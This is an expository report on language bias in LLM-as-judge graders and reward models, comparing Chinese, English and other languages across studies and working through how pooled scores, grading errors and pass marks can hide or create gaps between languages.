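The judges in Yin's test could usually avoid favoring a language by recognizing that the two responses said the same thing and declaring a tie. A judge with a mild bias toward English would probably still declare a tie, so the test would miss the bias. The judges in *Fairness or Fluency?* had to choose, so even a slight bias could decide the verdict when they couldn't identify the right answer.

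In the forced choice, a weaker grasp of Chinese can look like a preference for English. Suppose a judge recognizes right answers more easily in English than in Chinese, but spots wrong answers equally well in both. It will be more accurate when the right answer is in English, and the formula will count this difference as a preference for English. Yin's test avoids this problem if the translation is good, because both responses then have the same content.

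The two experiments also used different judges and different kinds of answers. LLMBar responses can be long and have their own style, which a translator may improve. If GPT-4.1 Mini's Chinese was smoother than the original English, Claude could have preferred the Chinese version for its quality. MMMLU answers are usually short exam options, which leave less room for style.

The results are therefore compatible, because a judge may rate two translations as equal and still favour English when it cannot determine which of two exam answers is right. A forced choice between Yin's translated responses would allow a more direct comparison, but neither team ran one. The direction of the bias can change again when a judge scores each answer alone, since English receives some of the lowest scores in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*.

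### The question, the answer and the instructions

Yin translated the question and both answers together, so the flips can't be traced to the language of any one of them. The self-evaluation experiment by Yeom and colleagues varied these languages separately. Ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answered 960 questions from each of three datasets, in every combination of question language and requested answer language. Each model then judged each of its answers six times, each time with the instruction in a different language. Since the question and the answer stayed the same, any change in the judgment came from the language of the instruction.

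Instead of collecting a written verdict, the team calculated the model's confidence from the scores that it gave to two possible next words:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(F − T))

T is the model's highest score for a form of "True", and F is its highest score for a form of "False". Equal scores give a confidence of 0.5.

The language of the instruction had a small effect on average. It changed the calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, by up to 0.04. French instructions gave the smallest error on all three datasets, and Korean or Chinese gave the largest. But the average error was between 0.27 and 0.37, so the models were badly calibrated in every language. The language of the instruction had even less effect on how well the models separated right answers from wrong ones.

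Changing the language of the instruction could reverse an individual judgment. One question, in English, asked when the Great Fire of London occurred, and the model correctly answered in French that it lasted from 2 to 6 September 1666. Its confidence in this answer was 1.00 when the instruction was in English or French, 0.18 in Korean, 0.03 in Japanese and 0.0001 in Chinese. Yeom and colleagues picked this example because it had the widest range of the 109 they considered, so it is far from typical. The words "True" and "False" stayed in English in every version, so the Chinese instruction mixed two languages, which may have contributed to the low figure.

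Such small shifts in average confidence can still change how models rank. When the team changed only the instruction from English to the other languages, six of the 45 pairs of models swapped order when ranked by calibration error. Llama-3.2-3B fell from second place to ninth, although none of its answers had changed.

Han and Kim describe a case in which the language of an instruction led to a wrong verdict. The rule, in Korean, was that the counselor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counselor had summarized the conversation, but marked the rule as violated because it misinterpreted the double negative. It gave the right verdict when the same rule was in English and when the Korean rule was phrased positively. The experiment did not include Chinese, so it is unknown whether Chinese double negatives cause the same problem.

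The language of the question had a large effect on the answers. On MMMLU, the models in the experiment by Yeom and colleagues scored 19.8 points higher on English questions than on Hindi ones when a program compared the chosen option with the correct letter. With marks from a separate judge, M-Prometheus-14B, the gap was only 3.8 points. The judge was far too generous on these questions, accepting 66.0% of the responses in a sample where human reviewers accepted 37.9%. Its marks could therefore make the models seem to do almost equally well in both languages.

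On free-text answers, the same judge was too strict, and more so for some languages. LSQA is a set of questions about the history, geography, society and celebrities associated with each of the six languages. When the requested answer language was Chinese, the judge's acceptance rate on LSQA was 11.3 percentage points lower than the reviewer's. For English and Korean, the rates were the same. The judge agreed with the reviewers on 91.5% of free-text answers when the requested answer language matched the language of the question, and on 84.5% when it didn't.

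The Chinese result is based on only about 50 answers, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Nearly every language had a different human reviewer, so a lenient reviewer of the Chinese answers would have had the same effect on the result as a strict judge.

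## What a pooled Chinese and English score conceals

Yin could measure how much accuracy judges lose in Chinese because each language had its own score. Chen and colleagues report only pooled scores for VAR, but they list how many test items came from each dataset, and nearly every dataset is either all Chinese or all English. These counts are enough to work out how large a gap between the two languages the pooled score could hide.

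### How VAR's test set divides

| Question type | Chinese | English | Multilingual | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 411 | 1,252 | 0 | 25% |
| Mathematics | 709 | 1,417 | 205 | 30% |
| Short answer | 617 | 540 | 0 | 53% |
| Classification | 710 | 261 | 0 | 73% |
| All | 2,447 | 3,470 | 205 | 40% |

The multilingual items come from MGSM, and the counts don't identify their languages. "Chinese" here means the question came from a Chinese dataset. The prompt templates are in English, and 56% of the test responses come from templates with an instruction to end with "The answer is" and the answer, so a response to a Chinese question may be partly or wholly in English.

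The shares reflect how many items the team drew from each dataset, not how often developers need to grade each kind of answer. All 710 Chinese classification items come from CLUEWSC, the largest dataset in the test set, which asks what a pronoun refers to. They make up 29% of the Chinese items. A developer who mainly grades mathematics answers in Chinese would need a very different mix.

### How low the Chinese accuracy could be

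The pooled score is an average weighted by the number of items:

pooled accuracy = 0.400 × Chinese accuracy + 0.567 × English accuracy + 0.033 × MGSM accuracy

Many combinations of Chinese and English accuracy give the same total, but the total limits which combinations are possible. The 7-billion-parameter xVerify scored 97.5%, which means 153 mistakes in 6,122 items. If all 153 were among the 2,447 Chinese items, its Chinese accuracy would be 93.7%, the lowest possible with that total. The table gives the same calculation for three other graders, including Prometheus 2, an open judge model.

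| Grader | Pooled accuracy | Mistakes | Lowest possible in Chinese | Lowest possible in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 153 | 93.7% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 96.4% | 221 | 91.0% | 93.6% |
| CompassJudger-1, 32 billion | 91.7% | 509 | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| Prometheus 2, 7 billion | 75.1% | 1,524 | 37.7% | 56.1% |

These figures are only bounds, and there is no evidence that any of these graders made all its mistakes in one language. But they show that a high pooled score leaves little room for a hidden weakness in one language, and that the room grows as the score falls. A grader that scores below 60% makes more mistakes than there are Chinese items, so its pooled score alone can't rule out that it failed every Chinese item.

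A grader with a pooled accuracy of 97.5% could be 95.7% accurate in Chinese and 98.7% accurate on everything else. It would then make mistakes more than three times as often in Chinese, even though the three-point gap is about the smallest that Yin measured between English and Chinese.

The accuracy figures for each question type narrow the possible range of Chinese accuracy for some types. xVerify made 3 mistakes on classification, so it must have marked at least 99.6% of the Chinese classification items correctly. It made 83 mistakes on mathematics, so its accuracy on Chinese mathematics could be as low as 88.3%. CompassJudger made 366 of its 509 mistakes on mathematics, and its accuracy on Chinese mathematics could be as low as 48.4%.

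VAR's generalization set has 6,468 items, of which 2,341 are Chinese. xVerify made 235 mistakes on the set, so its accuracy on the Chinese items would be 90.0% even if every mistake were on one of them. However, 36 of the mistakes were on short answers, which are all in English in this set, so its Chinese accuracy was at least 91.5%.

### Why separate totals would still mislead

Chen and colleagues could calculate separate Chinese and English totals from their data. The difference between them would not measure the effect of language, because the Chinese items are mostly classification and short answers, while the English items are mostly multiple choice and mathematics.

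Suppose that language made no difference, so that each grader was exactly as accurate on Chinese items as on English items of the same type. Combining the published accuracy for each type with the item counts would then give these totals:

| Grader | Chinese total | English total |
|---|---|---|
| xVerify, 7 billion parameters | 97.8% | 97.3% |
| CompassJudger-1, 32 billion | 93.1% | 91.2% |
| JudgeLM, 13 billion | 72.7% | 61.4% |
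| Math-Verify rules | 60.9% | 68.2% |

JudgeLM would seem 11 points better in Chinese only because it is good at classification and poor at multiple choice. Math-Verify would seem 7 points worse in Chinese because it is built for formulas and fails at classification.

The results for the two versions of Auto-J are hard to interpret for the same reason. On the test set, the bilingual version beat the larger one by more than four points on both multiple choice and mathematics, where most items are English, but lost by 11 points on classification, where most are Chinese. This suggests that its overall lead did not come from better Chinese. The evidence is mixed, however, because the bilingual version won by 8 points on the generalization set's classification items, half of which are Chinese.

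Comparing the languages within one question type would help, but the datasets would still differ. A comparison of classification questions would set CLUEWSC against AgNews, which asks for the topic of an English news story. The short-answer questions include idiom questions from CHID in Chinese and DROP's questions about a passage in English.

A grader's accuracy also depends on the share of right answers, which can differ between datasets. The published accuracy and F1 figures imply that about 70% of the classification responses in the test set were right, but only 42% to 46% of the mathematics responses. A grader that accepts 90% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones has an accuracy of 92.4% when 70% of the answers are right and 94.5% when 44% are. This two-point difference comes entirely from the mix of answers, so a comparison between languages should report the acceptance rates for right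 and wrong answers separately.

### A benchmark that does report both languages

*CompassJudger-1* (Cao, Lam and colleagues, 2024) reports Chinese and English scores separately on its own benchmark, JudgerBench. One part of the benchmark tests whether judges agree with people who voted between two responses. It uses about 750 votes in each language, the English ones from Chatbot Arena and the Chinese ones from a similar site, CompassArena. The largest CompassJudger agreed with 61.4% of the English votes and 61.2% of the Chinese ones.

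The judge's total scores in Chinese and English are nearly equal, but its scores on individual topics differ widely between the two languages. In the humanities, it agreed with 49% of the English votes and 69% of the Chinese ones, while for code it agreed with 75% in English and 61% in Chinese. Each of the ten topics has only about 75 votes per language on average, so a gap of up to about 16 points could be chance. But all ten models tested as judges did better in Chinese on the humanities and better in English on code. Because they share this pattern, the most likely cause is the items, since some people's votes are harder to predict than others.

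JudgerBench's overall score averages four numbers that measure different things: agreement with the English votes, agreement with the Chinese votes, and two measures of agreement with GPT-4o. GPT-4o scores 0.818 overall and CompassJudger scores 0.727, but GPT-4o automatically gets a perfect 1 on the two measures of agreement with itself. Its agreement with people was 66.4% in English and 60.8% in Chinese, and neither figure can be recovered from the 0.818 alone.

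### Could VAR's paired mathematics questions isolate language?

Two of VAR's mathematics datasets have a Chinese half and an English half. If the halves were translations of each other, they could be used to compare a grader's performance in the two languages, which the totals don't allow.

LiveMathBench comes close to a fair comparison between the two languages. According to *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024), which introduced it, all 119 questions exist in both Chinese and English. Of these, 62 came from China's mathematical Olympiad and mock college entrance exams, and 57 came from two American competitions. Each language therefore has both original and translated questions, so poor translation would not affect only one language.

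All the mathematics in VAR's generalization set comes from LiveMathBench, with 1,127 responses to English questions and 821 to Chinese ones. The numbers differ because Chen and colleagues selected responses without keeping the English and Chinese versions of each question together. VAR also seems to include LiveMathBench's "hard" subset, whose 21 English and 24 Chinese questions do not match one to one. Chen and colleagues could still take the questions that appear in both languages, match responses from the same model and prompt type, and compare how often xVerify accepts right and wrong answers in each language.

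This would be the best test of language that VAR allows, but it has two weaknesses. The models solved each problem separately in each language, so the responses are not parallel even though the questions are. The final answers are mostly numbers and formulas, so a good result would not show that xVerify can match Chinese names or sentences.

The other dataset, *OlympiadBench* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2024), can't be used in this way. Its 2,125 English problems come from international Olympiads, and its 6,351 Chinese problems come from Chinese competitions and mock college entrance exams. On the mathematics problems without images, GPT-4 solved 30.4% of the English ones, 16.4% of those from Chinese competitions and 38.0% of those from Chinese mock exams. The two Chinese scores differ from each other by more than either differs from the English score. Whether the Chinese problems look harder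 or easier than the English ones therefore depends on how many come from each Chinese source.

### How grading errors create a false gap

A grader that makes more mistakes in one language can make a tested model look weaker in that language when it isn't. Let p be the model's true accuracy, s the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The model's observed accuracy is then

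observed accuracy = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly in both languages. In English, the grader accepts 98% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. In Chinese, it accepts 92% and 4%. The model's scores are

English: 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 78.8%

Chinese: 0.92 × 0.80 + 0.04 × 0.20 = 74.4%

The model seems 4.4 points worse in Chinese, although it gives the same number of right answers in both languages. The grader's accuracy on these answers is 98.0% in English and 92.8% in Chinese. If 40% of the answers were Chinese, as in VAR, its pooled accuracy would be 95.9%, about half a point below GPT-4o's score on VAR. So a grader can score well on a pooled benchmark and still produce a false gap of more than four points between the languages.

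The size of the gap depends on how good the model is:

| True accuracy in both languages | English score | Chinese score | False gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 0 points |
| 50% | 50.0% | 48.0% | 2.0 points |
| 80% | 78.8% | 74.4% | 4.4 points |
| 95% | 93.2% | 87.6% | 5.6 points |

A weak model gives few right answers for the grader to reject, and the extra wrong answers the grader accepts in Chinese make up for those rejections. A strong model gives many right answers, so the grader can wrongly reject more of them. With this grader, a series of improving models would seem to fall further behind in Chinese.

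Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that in general an imperfect judge overstates accuracy when p is below f / (f + 1 − s) and understates it when p is above. Here p is the model's true accuracy, f is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and s is the share of correct answers it accepts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues warn that some reported improvements may come from judges' errors rather than better models.

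The same errors can also affect a comparison between two models. Suppose model A is right on 90% of English questions and 70% of Chinese ones, and model B the reverse, with equal numbers of questions in each language. Both have a true accuracy of 80%. With the grader above, A scores 77.0% and B 76.2%, a small difference that favors the model that is better at English.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found much larger distortions in real data. The study compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, an English exam benchmark. In mathematics, Gemma was 0.3 points ahead but appeared 4.6 points behind when Mistral Large was the judge. In biology, it was 4.8 points ahead but appeared 12.7 points behind. The judge was much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's biology answers than in Qwen's, with a difference between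 s and f of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The study compared models rather than languages, but the formula works the same way for both.

### Correcting the score needs figures for each language

If s and f are known, the formula can be solved for the true accuracy:

p = (observed accuracy − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 1978 paper. It was first used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. A developer can estimate s and f from a sample of human-marked answers.

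In the example with 80% true accuracy, correcting the Chinese score with the grader's Chinese error rates gives (0.744 − 0.04) / (0.92 − 0.04), or 80%. The English rates would give only 75.4%. Rates from a pooled sample, 40% of it Chinese, would give 81.9% for English and 77.2% for Chinese, slightly widening the false gap. Fiedler found the same problem between models. Correcting both models' biology scores with one shared set of error rates made Gemma appear 33 points behind instead of 12.7.

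Judges that give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts have a similar problem. When one pass mark applies to all languages, pass rates can differ between languages just because the judge scores some of them higher. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* reports that a separate correction for each language reduced these differences by 60.9% on average. An average across languages can also hide which judge is more generous in each language. Mahmood and colleagues found that in 7 of the 15 pairs of judges, the judge that gave higher average scores in one language gave lower ones in another. Their comparison can't detect a bias that all the judges share, such as scoring Chinese five points too low. Detecting that would require human marks or another trusted reference.

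### What pooling adds

Pooling makes a benchmark broader. Without its Chinese datasets, VAR's test set would lose more than half of its short answers, and its classification questions would cover only news topics. It also would not test graders on Chinese idioms or on the names and dates in *Chinese SimpleQA*.

A broad collection also reveals more kinds of grading error. Liu and colleagues identified more than 30 error patterns from their annotators' explanations, and many have little to do with language. For example, if a question asks for an expression in its simplest form, a grader should reject an equivalent but unsimplified answer. If the reference lists several acceptable answers, a response needs to match only one. A grader that learns these rules from English examples may be able to apply them in Chinese, and vice versa. Pooling also helps with rare cases, such as the 199 invalid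 responses in VerifierBench, because splitting them by language would leave small samples.

Pooling the two languages makes the score more precise because the sample is larger, but for VAR the gain is small. At 97.5% accuracy, the margin of error is about 0.4 points for the whole test set, 0.6 points for the Chinese items alone, and 1.5 points for the 411 Chinese multiple-choice items. The true margins are somewhat wider because many responses answer the same question. For instance, the 186 responses from AIME 2024 come from a competition set of only 30 questions. VAR is still large enough for Chen and colleagues to report a useful score for each language alongside the pooled one.

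## Whether Chinese and English can stand for other languages

Separate Chinese and English scores give a developer no direct evidence of how a grader behaves in Hindi or Ukrainian. Testing in dozens of languages is expensive, so it would help if these two could represent the rest. They are unrelated and use different scripts, which suggests a wide sample. But both have far more training text than most languages, so they may be unusual in the same way.

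### The same bad answers in 23 languages

The most direct evidence comes from *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, in which a University of Cambridge team took items from RewardBench, the English test of reward models, and from its translations into 22 other languages. Each item has a better and a worse answer, and the main analysis used only the scores that graders gave the worse one. The content is the same in every language, so an impartial grader should give an answer the same score in all 23.

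Four judges marked the answers from 1 to 5, and four reward models gave numerical scores, which the team converted to a common scale centered on zero. Each reward model scored 100 answers per language in each of four categories: chat, harder chat, reasoning and safety. These are the averages over all categories:

| | Judges | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Highest language | 3.71 (Hindi) | 0.54 (Greek) |
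| Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| Lowest language | 3.20 (Italian) | −0.54 (English) |

The gap between Chinese and English is only about 15% of the full range across languages for both kinds of grader. The reward models are strictest in Chinese, English and Indonesian. For the judges, Chinese ranks 12th of 23, but its average is much closer to the lowest than to the highest. A developer who tested only Chinese and English would miss most of the spread and conclude that language hardly affects the scores.

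The reward models gave higher scores to languages with a smaller share of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. The rank correlation was −0.81 for the reward models and weaker for the judges. The judges' instructions were in the language of each item, so the wording of a translated instruction may have affected their marks. The reward models received no instructions, so translated wording can't explain their scores.

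Translation quality may also affect the scores. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) produced the translations in *M-RewardBench* with Google Translate, then had people check them and removed items with several errors or with tasks that only make sense in English, such as finding rhymes for "moon". *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* mistakenly describes them as professional human translations. Clumsy wording would normally lower a score, so it is unlikely to explain the high scores in Hindi and Greek.

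### Individual graders

The gap between Chinese and English scores is smaller when averaged over several graders than it is for any one grader. This table averages each grader's scores over the four categories.

| Grader | Chinese | English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-32B (judge) | 4.07 | 3.84 | +0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (judge) | 3.46 | 3.28 | +0.18 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B (judge) | 3.14 | 2.97 | +0.17 |
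| M-Prometheus-14B (judge) | 2.67 | 2.92 | −0.25 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B (reward model) | −0.70 | −1.24 | +0.54 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B (reward model) | 0.17 | −0.14 | +0.31 |
| URM-Llama-8B (reward model) | −0.17 | −0.30 | +0.13 |
| BTRM-Qwen-7B (reward model) | −0.81 | −0.46 | −0.35 |

Six graders scored the Chinese answers higher and two scored them lower, so the differences partly cancel out in the average. The differences can be larger within a category. For example, on harder chat questions, Skywork-Llama averaged −0.90 in Chinese and −2.09 in English.

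A grader's Chinese score can wrongly suggest that it is strict outside English. M-Prometheus marked the Chinese answers more strictly than the English ones, but its average score for the Hindi answers was 3.18, higher than for either.

### One pass mark for every language

Developers usually test reward models by pairwise accuracy, which can't detect a shift that affects all answers in a language equally. If a reward model added two points to every Ukrainian answer, the ranking within each pair of Ukrainian answers would stay the same. But more Ukrainian answers would pass a fixed cut-off, such as the one in a safety filter.

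The Cambridge team set the cut-off at the median score and compared how many answers passed in each language. The average gap between the highest and lowest pass rates was 20 percentage points for reasoning, 34 for chat, 37 for safety and 43 for harder chat. In one safety test, Skywork-Llama accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones, although it ranked the better answer higher in 93% of the English pairs and 87% of the Ukrainian pairs. It scored one bad answer, to the question of why free speech leads to hate speech, at −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian.

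A test in only Chinese and English would have shown little of this. Skywork-Llama's average safety score was −2.72 in English, −2.18 in Chinese and −0.75 in Ukrainian. The gap between Chinese and English is about a quarter of the gap between Ukrainian and English. Setting a separate cut-off for each language would require data in every language.

Pairwise accuracy varied more across languages than the team suggests. On Hebrew chat, URM-Llama ordered only 56% of the pairs correctly, compared with 97% in English. The team also counted ties as correct, which inflates the accuracy of judges that can give only five different scores.

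Two further judges, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern on safety and harder chat. GPT-4.1 mini had acceptance gaps of 14 to 20 points, and Qwen3-32B had gaps of 30 to 33. In all four tests, English was among the three languages judged most strictly, while Chinese was never among the three judged most strictly or the three judged most generously. The team calls these judges frontier models, but much stronger ones were available by late 2026. The team did not test GPT-6.1, but its gaps may be smaller here too, because it was far more consistent than older judges on exam questions in 23 languages.

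### Why an unfamiliar language might score higher

The team suspected that a model gives higher scores in languages where it is less certain what a good answer looks like. They measured uncertainty by adding up the negative log probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, without averaging them as perplexity does. For the base models of three of the four reward models, uncertainty was lower in English and Chinese, the usual bilingual pair, than in any of the other 21 languages.

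Languages with higher totals tended to get higher scores, but the totals are a doubtful measure of uncertainty. For URM-Llama's base model, the Hebrew total was 2.6 times the English one, while the averages per token were almost the same, at 34.0 and 33.5. The totals therefore mostly reflect how many tokens a text is split into. The averages are also implausibly high, since a model that guessed at random among Llama 3.1's roughly 128,000 tokens would average about 12. There may be an error in the calculation.

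For another measure, which doesn't use token probabilities, the team sampled five judgments of each answer and measured how much they differed in meaning. Languages with more disagreement tended to get higher marks from both Qwen-2.5-72B (correlation 0.68) and Llama-3.1-70B (0.65).

Uncertainty is at most part of the explanation. On harder chat questions, language accounted for another 19% of the variation in Skywork-Llama's scores after the team controlled for the token totals. Within a single language, three of the four reward models tended to give lower scores to chat answers with higher totals, the opposite of the pattern between languages.

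### Good answers may score lower

Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) found in *MM-EVAL* that good answers get lower scores in languages with less data. The Cambridge result, which seems to contradict this, comes from bad answers. A grader that is worse at telling good answers from bad ones in those languages could produce both findings.

A grader might give a good answer 4.5 and a bad one 2.0 in English, but 4.0 and 2.5 in Hindi. A study of bad answers would then find that the grader favors Hindi, while a study of good answers, such as Fu and Liu's, would find that it favors English. This might explain why studies disagree, but they also use different graders and tasks.

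The Cambridge team's tables give it some support. Greek, Hebrew, Arabic and Hindi had the four highest reward-model scores and the four lowest average pairwise accuracies on chat and safety, while English had the lowest scores and the highest accuracy. If a language raised all scores by the same amount, accuracy would not change. Chinese fits the pattern less well, because its scores were nearly as low as the English ones but its accuracy was 8 points lower.

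Son and colleagues tested the idea more directly, with good and bad answers in 122 languages. Each request was for an example of a reading comprehension test. The good answer was a real test that human translators had put into each language, and the bad answer combined a passage, question and answer choices from different tests. There were 50 deliberately easy items per language. GPT-4, Prometheus 2 and Skywork-Llama gave good and bad answers more similar scores in languages with less web text.

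Some individual mistakes were extreme. Prometheus 2 scored a good answer 5 out of 5 in English but 1 in Malayalam, where its explanation mentioned a device's battery life that was nowhere in the text. It scored a scrambled answer 1 in English but 5 in Amharic.

Son and colleagues summarize the effect in a consistency index:

index = (1/N) × Σ (gap in language i / largest gap in any language)

N is the number of languages, and the gap is the average score of good answers minus that of bad ones. Suppose the gap is 3 points in English, 2.7 in Chinese and 0.9 in Amharic. Dividing each gap by 3 gives 1, 0.9 and 0.3, so the index is their average, 0.73. With only Chinese and English, it would be 0.95, and the grader would seem almost perfectly consistent. In the actual test, OpenAI's judges scored about 0.8 or higher, while the open judges and reward models rarely exceeded 0.6.

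These easy items don't prove that the same thing happened in the Cambridge experiment. But that team must already have scores for the better answers, because pairwise accuracy depends on those scores. If they fall in languages with less web text while the scores of the worse answers rise, the hypothesis is right. If both rise equally, the graders are more generous in those languages.

### Choosing the better answer

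Chinese is a better guide to other languages when a grader only has to choose between two answers. Gureja and colleagues tested judges and reward models on their translated pairs. For all 23 graders in their full results, accuracy in Chinese was within three points of the average over the 22 translated languages. English was a poorer guide because accuracy fell after translation, by about 3% on average for judges and by more than 8% for reward models.

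A grader can be much less accurate in the hardest languages than in an average one such as Chinese. The reward model URM-Llama scored 79.0% in Chinese but 64.0% in Hebrew, and another, Tülu 2.5, scored 65.7% in Chinese but 56.3% in Hindi. The choice of language matters less for a judge like GPT-4 Turbo, which scored between 81.9% and 85.2% in every translated language. Native speakers confirmed that most labels were still right after translation into Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish, but Gureja and colleagues report no such check for Chinese.

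They also had graders choose the better of two translations, either between English and Chinese or between English and German. The ten best graders were all more accurate on translations into Chinese than into English, for both easy and hard pairs. On hard pairs with German, six were more accurate on translations into German and four on translations into English. Findings for Chinese and English may therefore not hold even for another language with plenty of data, although each result rests on only 100 pairs.

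Whether graders do better in English or Chinese also depends on where the items come from. On the translated RewardBench pairs, all eight graders in the Cambridge experiment did better in English on both chat and safety, by an average of about 3 points for the judges and 8 for the reward models. On items written for each language, graders often do better in Chinese.

In the chat part of MM-Eval, people wrote and ranked the conversations in their own languages. In the mathematics part, the questions are translations, but Qwen2.5-72B solved them separately in each language, and the grader must tell a right solution from a wrong one. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a third benchmark, CARB, with 8,576 prompts about ten cultures. It covers everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety and language, including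 idioms. The grader must pick the best of four answers, so a random guess is right 25% of the time.

| Benchmark | Grader | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated RewardBench, chat | Skywork-Llama-8B | 91.0% | 99.0% |
| Translated RewardBench, safety | Qwen-2.5-72B | 82.7% | 87.0% |
| MM-Eval, mathematics | GPT-4o | 80.1% | 78.3% |
| MM-Eval, chat | GPT-4o | 90.2% | 71.1% |
| CARB | Qwen3-235B | 81.4% | 71.5% |
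| CARB | GPT-4.1 | 78.3% | 71.5% |
| CARB | INF-ORM-Llama-70B | 71.9% | 77.5% |

All four OpenAI judges in MM-Eval did better in Chinese on both chat and mathematics. But the chat test had only 41 Chinese items, and its conversations differ between languages. A high score also doesn't always mean that the grader is strong in the language. GPT-4 scored 85.4% on mathematics in Telugu and 75.7% in English. Son and colleagues suggest that Qwen's wrong solutions are less convincing in languages where it is weaker, so they are easier to reject.

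MM-Eval's largest differences between languages appear in parts that have no Chinese items, so its Chinese results would not have revealed them. Accuracy in languages with little data was about 13% below English on questions about features such as rhyme and spelling, and about 18% below on safety.

Among the ten best graders on CARB, all seven judges did better on the Chinese items than on the English ones, while all three reward models did better on the English items. The items differ between cultures, so differences in difficulty may partly explain these gaps. INF-ORM's score was lower still in Vietnamese, at 64.3%, and all seven judges scored 6 to 12 points lower in Arabic than in Chinese.

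Zhang and colleagues also changed individual features of answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture. The best graders' scores changed most when the cultural facts changed, while weaker graders' scores were more affected by superficial changes, such as translating the answer into another language. When the prompt was in Chinese, the best reward model scored answers fairly consistently across languages, but two others scored English answers higher.

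Translated benchmarks may also be a poor guide to how useful a reward model is in practice. Zhang and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a language model and then tested it on cultural questions. Scores on M-RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, compared with more than 60% for CARB. CARB had an advantage because it covers subjects similar to those in the test. But Son and colleagues also found almost no relation between M-RewardBench scores and how well five reward models picked solutions to competition mathematics problems. The Cambridge findings come from the same translated items, so the language effect could be larger or smaller on text that people originally wrote in each language.

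### Varieties of Chinese

One Chinese score may not even represent all written Chinese. Mainland China uses Simplified characters, while Hong Kong and Taiwan use Traditional ones. M-RewardBench lists both under a single entry for Chinese and reports one score. *Characterizing Bias* (2025) compares language models in the two scripts, but graders need to be tested separately.

Converting between simplified and traditional characters does not remove every regional difference. The footballer David Beckham's name is written 贝克汉姆 on the mainland, 貝克漢 in Taiwan and 碧咸 in Hong Kong. A verifier with the mainland name as its reference answer could reject a correct response that uses the Hong Kong name, even after conversion.

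Exam results also show that Traditional and Simplified characters need separate tests, as do Hong Kong and Taiwan. *Measuring Hong Kong Massive Multi-Task Language Understanding* (2025) tested models on questions about Hong Kong and other subjects, in Traditional characters and in a Simplified version made by GPT-4o. Most models scored higher in Traditional characters, whereas an earlier Taiwanese benchmark, TMMLU+, had suggested that models not built for Traditional Chinese do better in Simplified. A Llama model with extra training on Taiwanese material did best on the Taiwanese benchmark but poorly on the Hong Kong one. These tests measure what models know, so they are mainly relevant to graders that have no reference answer.

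Cantonese, which has more than 85 million speakers, differs from Mandarin in vocabulary and grammar. For example, the Cantonese question 幸運餅乾原自邊度嚟? ("Where did fortune cookies originate?") uses 邊度 for "where", while Mandarin uses 哪里. For *How Well Do LLMs Handle Cantonese?*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) translated four benchmarks into Cantonese with help from OpenAI's models and had four trilingual reviewers correct the translations.

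xFinder extracted the answers to the multiple-choice and mathematics questions, although its published accuracy is for English datasets only. Gemma-2-27B answered 68% of the science questions correctly but only 9.7% of the school arithmetic problems, and 2.7% when the prompt included five worked examples. This result in particular needs checking by hand, because the model may have failed at the arithmetic or xFinder may have failed to extract its answers.

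For open questions, Jiang and colleagues measured how closely a response resembled the reference answer. On one measure, based on the longest sequence of words the two texts share, ChatGPT scored 25.1 and GPT-4o scored 17.6. Yet GPT-4o solved 83% of the Cantonese arithmetic problems, while ChatGPT solved only 23%. The tasks are different, but a measure like this can give a higher score to familiar phrasing than to a correct answer.

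Mandarin results can't show how well a grader works in other languages. In the safety institutes' joint tests, the judge disagreed with people more than twice as often in Mandarin as in Cantonese, although Cantonese has much less training data.

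## What makes a grader more reliable in both languages

A developer who finds that a grader makes more mistakes in Chinese than in English can train it on more languages, rewrite its instructions, combine it with other graders or give Chinese its own pass mark. Each remedy corrects a different fault. Most experiments on these remedies measure accuracy in each language, and few show whether the grader's verdicts still change when an item is translated.

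### Training a judge on many languages

*MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) introduces a family of judges trained on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. An mR3 judge receives a question, one or two answers and written criteria. It reasons at length, then gives a score, a choice or a yes-or-no verdict.

The team started with more than 3 million examples, including votes between chatbot answers, exam questions, mathematics, code and safety cases. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judged the examples in three settings:

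| Instructions and criteria | Reasoning |
|---|---|
| English | English |
| Language of the item | English |
| Language of the item | Language of the item |

The team kept an example only if all three verdicts were right and a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, failed at least once in five attempts. This filter left hard examples with reliable reasoning to learn from. But it also removed every example on which GPT-OSS-120B's verdict depended on the language of the instructions or the reasoning, and those may be the most useful for teaching consistency.

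Of the 72 languages, eight with plenty of data, including Chinese and English, supply 61% of the examples, while 22 others have only 34 examples between them.

The table compares mR3 with R3, a similar family of judges trained only on English, and with M-Prometheus, an earlier multilingual judge. All the models except GPT-OSS-120B have 14 billion parameters. The instructions were in English, and the figures are pairwise accuracy.

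| Judge | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench (translations) | MM-Eval (18 languages) | IndoPref (Indonesian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
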